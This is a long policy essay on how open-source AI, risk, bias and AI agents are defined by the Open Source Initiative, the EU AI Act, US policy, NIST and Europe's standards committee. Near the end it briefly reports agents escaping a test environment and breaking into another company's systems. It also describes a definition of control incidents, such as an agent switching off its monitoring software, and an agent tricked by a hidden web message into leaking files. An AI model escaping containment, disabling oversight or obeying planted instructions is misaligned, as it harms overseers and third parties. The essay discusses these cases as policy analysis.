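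Several participants suggested compromises. Zacchiroli wanted two labels, one for models with open data and one for models without it. Roman Shaposhnik of the Apache Software Foundation suggested that companies release the part of their data that was already open. Samj would have accepted datasets under any licence, or with no licence, as long as the developer made them available. The Open Source Initiative kept a single label, which it describes as a binary threshold. Other groups have since developed graded measures of openness.

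### What the complaints suggest about influence

Meta sponsored the organisation but probably did not control the outcome, since it rejected the definition, which excluded its best-known model, Llama. The organisation tested its drafts partly by checking that Llama failed. But Meta may still have got what it wanted on the data. Its lawyer voted against requiring the data, the next draft made it optional, and the final text did not require it.

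This meets the first two tests for influence, a recorded position and a change towards it, but little evidence connects Meta to the result. Meta had two votes in a group of eight, and the Open Source Initiative says the classification stayed the same once it removed the negative votes. Another good explanation is that the board wanted real examples, and EleutherAI's Pythia might have failed a stricter rule. Three of the six members of the Pythia group came from EleutherAI, a non-profit, so the participants with the clearest stake in a lenient data rule weren't from a large company.

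The sponsors' interests also differed. Google's T5 met the definition, while Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 2 did not. Amazon had a representative in the early drafting group, but Callaway, who worked for its cloud division, publicly called for open data. It is therefore unclear what the industry would have asked for if it had controlled the text.

The Open Source Initiative's sponsorship fell by almost a third in 2025, the year after it published its definition. The organisation acknowledged "some churn in our list of sponsors" in *It's 2025 we're ready for more Open Source* (2025). Some companies may have left because they were dissatisfied with the definition they had helped pay for, but the organisation blames a weaker economy and the change of executive director. It hasn't published sponsors' reasons.

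Companies could also have affected the definition without lobbying for particular words. Luis Villa of the software company Tidelift told MIT Technology Review that industry would ignore a definition it didn't accept and decide for itself what "open" meant. The Open Source Initiative wanted a large part of the industry to adopt its definition, so it had a reason to avoid demands most developers would refuse. That may be why releasing the data stayed optional. Zacchiroli described the choice as following the market or pulling it towards more openness. The final text does some of both, because it leaves the data optional but would still require most large developers to disclose far more than they do now.

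The definition also appears to have influenced Meta. According to a Euronews article quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News*, the company called its new Llama 4 models "open weight" rather than "open source" in April 2025, after critics said they didn't meet the definition.

### Reconsideration in 2026

By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had become a political issue in the United States, and dozens of companies had declared support for them. In its statement of 16 September, the Open Source Initiative agreed that such models increase competition and let people run AI on their own computers, but insisted that parameters alone don't make a model open source. The statement describes open source AI as including "either the training data or a detailed account" of it, so the organisation's position on data had not changed.

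The annual report, published in June, promised to "advance" the AI definition during 2026. The main result so far is a series of meetings, Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The first was in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October. According to the invitation, Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon*, people from universities, companies, governments and civil society would examine the definition's impact and "shape its practical application across sectors". The organisation wanted a small group of experts and asked guests not to share the registration link. Choosing participants this way may help the discussion, but critics of the 2023 drafting group had complained about this kind of selection.

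It isn't clear whether the salons will lead to a revision. In *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026), subtitled "Shaping the OSAID, Together" (OSAID is its abbreviation for the definition), the Open Source Initiative described them as discussions about the future. It has not announced a draft or a date for a new version. When it published version 1.0, it planned for a committee to suggest changes every three months. Two years later, version 1.0 is still the one on its website.

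## Open source AI as a ground for legal exemption

The Open Source Initiative's definition is not legally binding, and the EU did not adopt it. The AI Act has its own test for "free and open-source" AI, and developers who meet it have less paperwork. The open-source label may soon bring more benefits. The European Commission published an Open Source Strategy in June 2026. Muto (2026) writes in *The EU Open Source Policy* that the strategy puts open source at the centre of Europe's push for digital independence, but warns that earlier endorsements of this kind have disappointed. In the United States, a government scheme for vetting new models reportedly does not cover open ones. A company can qualify for such benefits by disclosing more, or by persuading officials to accept a definition it already meets.

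### Which duties fall away

The EU AI Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and general-purpose models. Under Article 2(12), it does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless the system is high-risk, falls under one of the bans, or has to meet the transparency rules for products such as chatbots and deepfake generators. These exceptions cover nearly all the systems that have duties under the Act, so the exemption has little effect. For example, a tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if it is free and open source.

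Developers of general-purpose models gain more. The European Commission lists three duties that they can escape:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model that qualifies | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
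| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the exemption, both taken from the Act's recitals. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information has already been transparent. But an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

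Publishing a model's parameters only partly replaces the documentation that an exempt developer doesn't have to provide. That documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations, and a developer can publish the parameters without revealing most of this information. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on an exempt model still has all the high-risk duties for its tool, but the model's developer does not have to give it the information that would help it comply.

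The Act lifts none of these duties for models with systemic risk, a status it presumes above 10^25 training operations. The Commission says only that an open licence isn't enough to exempt such a model. The likely reason is that the exemption is justified by transparency, and publishing a model doesn't make it less able to help with a cyberattack. Anyone who downloads the parameters can also train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall the copies. Openness has the benefit of letting outside researchers look for faults in a model, but usually only after its release.

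### The Commission's conditions

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the developer has all the ordinary duties. The Commission's guidelines give examples of disqualifying terms, including limits to research use, bans on redistribution, and extra licensing for products above a certain number of users. The last example describes the 700-million-user clause in Meta's Llama licence, although this part of the guidelines doesn't name Meta. Developers may still require credit or require others to share modified versions on the same terms. They may also verify who is downloading the model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

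The guidelines are inconsistent about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond the rules on credit and sharing, but a later one lets a licence restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer that forbids using its model to design weapons could cite the later paragraph to claim the exemption, and an official could cite the earlier one to refuse it.

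The model must also be free of charge, and the Commission interprets this strictly. A developer doesn't qualify if it charges businesses but not academics, requires users to buy support to get access, or offers the model only on a website of its own that charges a fee or shows advertising. The Commission also treats personal data demanded for access as payment, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Optional support and premium versions are acceptable if the free model works without them, so a company can sell a better version of a model it gives away.

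Finally, the developer must publish the model's parameters and enough information about its architecture, usage, capabilities and limitations for others to build it into a product. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or the training code.

### The two tests compared

| Subject | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Open Source Initiative's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Public | Public |
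| Architecture | Public description | Included in the code |
| Training code | Not required | Complete |
| Training data | Public summary, which every provider owes | Complete description, with lists of public and purchasable data |
| Restrictions on harmful use | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed |
| Charging | Detailed limits | No separate rule |
| Most capable models | No exemption | Same test as for other models |
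| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody officially |

Mistral 7B, a small model, probably qualifies for the EU AI Act's open source exemption but fails the Open Source Initiative's definition because its training data and training code are unpublished. *The Open Source AI Lie*, a blog post that compares five models, lists it as having an Apache 2.0 licence and no restrictions on use. The Act doesn't require developers to publish training data or code, so Mistral should get the exemption if its information on architecture and use is good enough. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is in the same position. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

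The Commission might also accept the limits on harmful use in BLOOM's licence, which the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out. Conversely, a university that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and published everything about it would normally get no exemption, even though the model would meet the Initiative's definition. The EU's test is stricter than the Initiative's about money and dangerous models, but much more lenient about disclosure.

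### What companies and developers asked for

In a joint paper in July 2023, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face, together with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Open Future and the dataset project LAION, asked for the Act to make clear that publishing open source components in a public repository creates no duties. They also asked for proportionate requirements for foundation models that took account of open source development. The Parliament's text from the previous month had exempted open source components but applied its foundation-model duties whatever the licence. The final Act is more lenient towards open models, as the group wanted.

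Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, helped draft a more general appeal that October, during the negotiations. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signatories included Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta, and Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister. The statement is evidence that a company and a minister publicly held the same view, but it proposed no wording for the Act.

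These documents don't link the exemption to any particular request, although one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen it. Universities and non-profits wanted an exemption for their own reasons, and France wanted to help Mistral. If Meta hoped for a version that covered Llama, it didn't get one in the guidelines. The guidelines suit Mistral better, since they let a company publish parameters under Apache 2.0, keep its data secret and sell premium versions, but that alone doesn't show that Mistral asked for them.

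### Open-washing

"Open-washing" means marketing a system as open while withholding what outsiders need to examine or reuse it. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), the aim can be to influence regulators as well as customers.

Before the AI Act became final, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) surveyed in detail 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. It assessed the text generators on 14 features, including the code, the licence, the parameters, several kinds of documentation, and the data for initial training and later tuning. Each feature scored 1 if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed. The paper linked every judgement to public evidence so that readers could dispute it.

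For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers had released little beyond the parameters. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, well below OLMo, AmberChat and BLOOMZ, a tuned version of BLOOM. Meta called Llama 2 open source but described its training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Among the image generators, Stable Diffusion was by far the most open. Outsiders had audited its image data and found pornography and harmful stereotypes that would have stayed hidden if the dataset had been secret.

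Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried that a model's licence would determine whether the Act exempted it. A company could then get the legal benefits by putting an approved licence on the model's parameters, the part that outsiders find hardest to interpret. The worry was partly justified, because a model can meet the Commission's conditions while its training data stays secret, although the conditions do require some documentation and rule out licences like Llama's.

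The survey's successor, the European Open Source AI Index, still rates new models. In December 2025 the index's editors wrote that Mistral 3, a family of models with up to 675 billion parameters, "fails to set a new standard for openness". One search of Hugging Face found 20,069 models with "open" in their name or metadata. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University explained that developers mean different things by the word, in a conference session described in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*.

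### Degrees of openness

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, sorts models into three classes of openness in its Model Openness Framework, rather than judging them simply open or not. The lowest, "Open Model", requires the parameters, the architecture and basic documentation under open licences. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and "Open Science" adds the training data and a research paper. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, has adopted the top class as its own standard, according to its *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), though it would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself. James Landay, who heads the institute, said that publishing only a model's parameters is "open distribution" and does not make the model open.

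In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma suggest replacing the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI" because systems are open to varying degrees.

*Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2026, breaks openness into components such as data, code, parameters and documentation. It grew out of a February 2024 workshop of more than 40 people from companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* lists Camille François of Columbia University and Yann LeCun among the authors, along with people from Mozilla, Current AI, the Open Source Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the work began.

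The paper argues that safety depends on the model and on the rest of the system, including its safeguards and how people deploy it. It sets no minimum for calling a model open, and a passage reproduced in The Living Library's *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* says the lack of "a definitive list of requirements" is intentional. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* presents this as a strength, because regulators and developers can weigh the trade-offs case by case. The lack of a minimum may also explain how people from Meta and the Open Source Initiative could put their names to the same text.

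A graded scale could make the law more precise. For example, the EU could require developers to send their test results to the authorities unless they had published them, and deal with the training data separately. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also expect a scale to be harder to lobby against. In juliaferraioli's thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they warned that a definition based on a licence gives companies "a single pressure point".

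But an openness scale can also give every company something to advertise. A model in the Linux Foundation's lowest class is called an "Open Model" even if nobody outside the company has seen its training data. A total score can also hide whether the training data is open. On the 14 features from the 2024 survey, a developer that opens both sets of parameters, the licence, the architecture, a preprint, a model card and an online interface would score 7. A developer that opens both sets of parameters, both sets of training data, the code, the code's documentation and a data sheet would also score 7, but only this second developer lets outsiders check what the model learned from.

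Regulators could give the two data features triple weight, making the maximum 18. The first developer would then score 7 (39%) and the second 11 (61%). Companies with secret data would oppose that weighting, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted. They acknowledged that their own comparison of scoring methods could serve as "a manual for lobbyists". A law would also need a pass mark, and companies could lobby over that too. Tying each exemption to the particular information a developer has published avoids both problems, so it seems a better use of graded openness than a total score.

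### "Open" models in American policy

In 2026, American officials and companies mostly talk about "open-weight" or "open" models, and neither term requires disclosure of training data. The main benefit of these labels comes from President Trump's June order on advanced AI. According to McDermott, the order gave three federal agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

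On 4 August the White House showed technology companies the resulting framework for voluntary vetting. It would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), citing American media, reported that the framework covered only closed American models with leading hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if they made a breakthrough. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) described a narrower assurance, that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". That wording alone would allow tests before release. The White House has kept the text private, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still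 listed the choice of covered models among the unknowns.

The vetting is voluntary, so the word "open" does not determine any formal duty. The exemption may still be valuable in practice, since a company that plans to publish its parameters avoids giving the government access for up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and Stanford HAI reports that the administration had already used an export-control order to force two Anthropic models offline.

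The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties. But one of those differences is that a developer can withdraw a closed model and can't recall an open one, which makes testing before release more useful for open models. A source gave Axios a more practical reason for leaving out Chinese developers: the framework relies on companies wanting Washington's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that". That reason doesn't explain why American open models should be exempt.

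Companies had asked for lenient treatment shortly before. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies published a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. News of the exemption came eleven days later. The timing suggests influence, but no earlier draft is public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the letter changed anything. The White House had promoted open models a year earlier in its AI Action Plan, partly to compete with China.

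The lobbying has since moved to Congress, where the trade association BSA urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). To protect such models by law, Congress would have to decide whether a licence like Llama's is open enough to qualify.

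## Risk and trustworthiness in NIST's documents

The US government also defines AI terms in non-binding documents. NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. Companies still copy its terms into internal policies and supplier contracts, and some legislators reward companies for following it.

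Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework for AI risk. A company that relies on NIST's text may have to argue in court about what NIST means by "risk" or "fair". Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change the conditions by revising its text, as it can under Colorado's 2024 law.

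### What the framework defines

NIST's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which "can be positive, negative, or both".

Suppose a hospital is considering software that decides which emergency patients to see first. In a given year, there is a 10% chance of a fault that would delay treatment for 200 people, or 20 delays on average. There is also a 90% chance that the software will speed up treatment for 1,000 people, or 900 on average. If risk meant only harm, the hospital's risk report would cover only the 20 delays. Under NIST's definition, the report can also include the 900 faster treatments, which make the software look beneficial overall.

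NIST doesn't set a maximum number of delays. Unless a law sets a limit, each organisation chooses its own tolerance for risk. NIST comes closest to setting a limit in its framework, where it advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which mean roughly the following:

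| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does its job accurately and consistently |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | Keeps intruders out and recovers from attacks and failures |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for it |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it reached an output and what the output means |
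| Privacy-enhanced | Protects personal data and people's control over it |
| Fair with harmful bias managed | Avoids discrimination and harmful bias |

### Drafting in public

NIST took 18 months to write the framework, with contributions from more than 240 organisations, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework*. It started with a request for information, then published a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022. NIST invited written comments on each draft for about six weeks and held a workshop during or soon after each comment period.

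NIST also put the comments on its website under the commenters' names. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's suggested sentence with NIST's next draft, whereas they can't find out who proposed a phrase in JTC 21, the European committee. The comparisons below involve only a few of the commenters, so they can't show how often companies succeeded or whether they did better than other groups.

### How "risk" changed

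NIST's concept paper defined risk broadly enough to include positive consequences. The March 2022 draft returned to a definition based on harm, describing risk as the extent to which someone or something "is negatively influenced" by a possible event. It mentioned only in passing that ISO regards certain risks as positive. In August NIST restored the broad definition, citing ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and kept it in the final text.

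A company has reason to prefer the broad definition because it can include the benefits of the company's product. But NIST had chosen that definition before anyone commented on a draft, and much of the wording comes from the ISO standard. Companies may have argued for it earlier, in their answers to the request for information.

The commenters did not divide neatly into companies and critics. CRA-I and CCC, two committees of the Computing Research Association, complained that the August draft defined risk neutrally but used the word almost entirely for harms, and asked NIST to correct this throughout. The technology consultancy Avanade was more concerned about harm. It wanted NIST to treat AI's energy use and the mining of materials for hardware as certain harms, not just possible ones. Avanade raised these environmental harms again in its comments on the second draft, so the first revision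 had evidently not satisfied it.

### What Amazon asked for

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, answered the August draft with suggested replacements for particular passages. Several of its suggestions closely match the final framework:

| Amazon's suggestion | Final framework |
|---|---|
| Make the list of characteristics open-ended | Adopted: the characteristics "include" the seven |
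| Add that trustworthy AI requires balancing the characteristics | Adopted in nearly the same words |
| Remove "physical or psychological harm" from the definition of "safe" | Adopted |
| Add that a model's developer and its deployer can see risk differently | Adopted in nearly the same words |
| Make the deployer responsible for trustworthiness in its particular use | Not adopted: responsibility is shared |
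| Delete a claim that AI spreads bias far beyond traditional discrimination | Partly adopted: the comparison went, but a warning about speed and scale stayed |
| Add a section on how the framework relates to ISO standards | Not adopted |

The sentence on balancing is the best evidence that a company influenced this text. Amazon proposed that "creating a trustworthy AI requires balancing each of these characteristics", depending on the use. The final version moved towards that position, with a sentence in the same place, directly after the list, that begins "Creating trustworthy AI requires balancing each of these characteristics". Another commenter could have sent the same sentence, but Amazon very probably at least contributed to the change.

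Amazon contributed less to the idea, since the August draft already acknowledged that "tradeoffs are always involved", as Amazon noted when it asked NIST to make the point earlier and more often. The new sentence is still somewhat useful to companies. A lender with an accurate but opaque model can cite it to argue that the lender gave up some explainability for accuracy, as NIST recommends. Amazon also objected to a passage that called secure but unfair systems "undesirable", arguing that a video game could be unfair and still be trustworthy. NIST kept the passage, and the lender's critics can cite it.

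The change to "safe" can be explained more simply as the correction of a misquotation. The August draft credited its definition, which included the words "physical or psychological harm", to an ISO/IEC document, and Amazon pointed out that the document didn't contain those words. NIST may have made the change because Amazon asked for it, but any careful editor would have made it anyway. The final definition, which Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces, covers only situations in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". Under the August wording, a companion chatbot that makes a lonely user more depressed was plainly unsafe. Now someone has to argue that "health" includes mental health, which is a good argument but one the company can dispute.

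Amazon wrote that a developer who releases a trained model can have a different perspective on risk from a deployer who puts it to a specific use, and that the deployer "has the responsibility to create a trustworthy AI system" for that use. In the final framework, NIST made almost the same statement about perspectives but concluded that everyone involved shares the responsibility. Google had sought a division of duties similar to Amazon's in the EU. Both proposals would have moved work from the companies that build models to their customers.

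### From fairness as a principle to "harmful bias managed"

The March 2022 draft divided its terms into three classes. Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* explains that developers directly control technical characteristics, such as accuracy, and can usually measure them with statistics. Socio-technical characteristics, such as safety and the management of bias, need human judgement. NIST put fairness in the third class, along with accountability and transparency, and called it a "guiding principle", meaning a broad social norm.

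Avanade thought this was the wrong way round, because reducing bias is something people do, while fairness is a quality a system can have. In August NIST dropped the classes and added "fair and bias is managed" to a single list of characteristics. Avanade then objected that "bias is managed" still didn't describe a system. It also argued that only people and organisations can be accountable, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded "like a marketing slogan". NIST kept all three expressions.

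The final text changed "bias" to "harmful bias", which narrows the characteristic. A clinic might deliberately set a screening tool to refer more patients from families with a hereditary disease. This statistical bias may save lives, and the clinic shouldn't have to remove it. But an employer could also use the word "harmful" to defend a hiring tool that favours graduates of certain universities, and a critic would first have to prove the harm. NIST had already written in August that bias "is not always a negative phenomenon", and the March draft used the phrase "harmful bias", so its staff could have made this change without prompting.

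ITI, a technology trade association, welcomed NIST's use of some of its earlier feedback in the August draft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applauded changes that reflected comments on the first draft but asked for further improvements. Neither statement is specific enough to connect the group with a particular term. The privacy organisation EPIC (2022) also commented on the August draft, so civil-society groups at least used the same comment process as the companies.

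### The consortium, the standards plan and zero drafts

In February 2024, NIST gave outside organizations another way to contribute to its work by forming a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute. Its more than 200 initial members included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as universities and civil-society groups. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and work with its staff, unlike people who send in comments.

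Consortium members had an extra chance to give their views on NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), also known as NIST AI 100-5. NIST drew on more than 65 comments about AI standards, held listening sessions and published a draft, which received another 57 comments. It then revised the draft in response to those comments and a discussion with the consortium. This is evidence that many kinds of organisation had access to NIST, but not that any company obtained a change to the plan.

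The plan describes American standard-setting as "private sector-led", with the federal government as one participant among many. It puts terminology in its top group, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", along with testing, risk management, training-data practices and incident response plans. Ways to explain a model's decisions are in the bottom group because the science isn't ready. If standards bodies follow this order, they will define "explainable" well before they can say how to test for it.

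Since March 2025 NIST has also written "zero drafts" for standards bodies. It collects ideas from anyone interested, turns them into an early draft and offers it to a standards body, whose members can rewrite it. NIST began with the documentation of models and datasets, and with methods for testing AI. Kris Shrishak saw an advantage for companies when a committee starts without a draft. A zero draft reduces that advantage, but it also gives companies a reason to approach NIST earlier.

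### Political direction

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes CAISI in *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) as the government's main point of contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems or do joint research.

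In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST acknowledges the instruction in a note later added to its *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST can weigh comments against one another and reject them, but this was an order. It is also poor evidence of industry influence, since few of the organisations that commented on the plan had emphasised "woke AI".

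NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In July 2026 the online framework still included guidance, under "Govern 3", for organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when managing risk. In August NIST's website still listed a revision as in progress.

The revision could have legal effects in Texas if NIST makes similar cuts in the Generative AI Profile, which lists information integrity and environmental impact among its risks. A company could then stop checking whether its chatbot spreads falsehoods and still claim the defence if it followed the rest of the profile.

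The Center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's September 2026 order to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the Center about six months earlier. If the report is accurate, a company that wants a different definition may have more to gain from lobbying the White House than from sending comments to NIST.

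### "AI agent" in 2026

An AI agent is, loosely, a system that acts for someone instead of only answering questions. It might book a flight, change a program's code or pay an invoice. NIST is still working out the vocabulary for agents, so companies can try to influence the definitions before many legal duties depend on them.

In January 2026 the Center asked for information on how to keep agents secure. The next month it launched a programme on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents simply as "capable of autonomous actions". ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's page for the programme, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*,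 also gives "cementing U.S. dominance" as a goal. Official policy is thus to have industry lead the work on standards and to help U.S. industry.

The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, because they might shape the standards before the standards affect procurement requirements and bank supervision. It listed deadlines in March and April for comments on security, requests to join listening sessions and comments on agents' identity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a related event in May, attended by more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and elsewhere.

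A fuller definition appeared in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies define agents as systems that take in information, interact with their surroundings and "autonomously execute actions" towards a goal set for them. These systems "typically" combine at least one generative model with software that gives it tools and lets it choose among actions.

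The word "typically" leaves it unclear which systems count as agents. A shop's AI assistant that can decide whether to refund a customer is an agent under this definition, and a chatbot that can only explain the refund policy probably isn't. A bank's fraud filter is harder to classify because it blocks suspicious payments without asking anyone, to pursue a goal the bank has set, but may contain no generative model. A bank would prefer a definition that requires such a model, while a company that sells monitoring tools for agents would gain customers from one that doesn't.

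The three agencies also define an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the operator's rules or get around its controls. An example is a programming agent that is told to fix an error and instead switches off the software that monitors it. A failed attempt to switch it off could be a "near-miss". The definition doesn't cover an agent that is tricked by a hidden message on a web page into sending out customers' files, because an attacker directed the action, but the theft may still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition.

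This distinction helps investigators separate a misbehaving agent from a hacked one, but it also gives developers an excuse. A company that told its agent to finish a task by any means necessary could argue that its instructions covered whatever the agent did next. The definition limits this argument by including "implicit" rules as well as written ones, so the company and its critics would have to argue about what the operator obviously did not want.

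The ten practices the agencies recommend are voluntary for now. They include limiting agents' network access, being able to shut agents down quickly, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. If a law or contract made these practices compulsory, the definition of "uninstructed" would help determine which incidents a company had to report.

Banks may feel the effects sooner. A 2026 framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains how to sort AI systems and agents into tiers of risk. The framework also covers human control, testing and outside suppliers, and has its own lexicon (OCC, 2026). How closely an examiner questions a bank about its fraud filter could depend on whether the filter counts as an agent, and two agencies could define the term differently.

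The October definition came from government agencies, and no company is known to have supplied it. Showing that a company influenced it would require finding the same wording in a response to the January request or in a record of the listening sessions.

Company participation is clearer in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI. One of its five authors works for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. The others come from NIST, Northeastern University and the UK AI Security Institute. The draft covers attacks on AI agents, and NIST intends its terms to "inform other standards" (NIST, 2026). Anyone may propose changes until 18 December 2026. On 24 November the Center also requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

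## Risk and bias in Europe's AI standards committee

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, works in confidence, unlike NIST. Yet its definitions of "risk" and "bias" can have more legal force than NIST's, because a company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity.

### What the committee has to define

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The European Ombudsman's 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that this task involves "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, the AI Act requires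 providers to reduce the risk of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level, but doesn't define that level.

Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, asked Corporate Europe Observatory how anyone could "technically translate human rights into standards". The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that its request for the standards emphasised the need for expertise in fundamental rights, and that far more civil society experts were taking part than in work on other product safety laws.

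By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had completed only one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management. It has been in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The table gives the stages listed in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) and, for cybersecurity, in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18282*.

| Subject | Stage |
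|---|---|
| Risk management | November 2025: working group still answering requests to reconsider the text |
| Managing bias | November 2025: working draft expected the next month |
| Quality and governance of datasets | November 2025: working draft expected the next month |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | November 2025: drafting under a newly approved scope |
| Accuracy and robustness | November 2025: drafting under a newly approved scope |
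| Cybersecurity | May 2026: submitted to public enquiry, with publication planned for January 2027 |

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then give final comments on the drafts. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote on a standard that did well at the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC explained that, in that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

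Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. The small groups save time, but they favour people whose employers can pay them to attend regularly. If CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, the first version of a standard could also gain legal effect before anyone has dealt with criticism of its definitions. EN 18286, the one standard now in use, did get a formal vote.

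### Two counts of the members

Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission have given conflicting accounts of who belongs to JTC 21.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory's count | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
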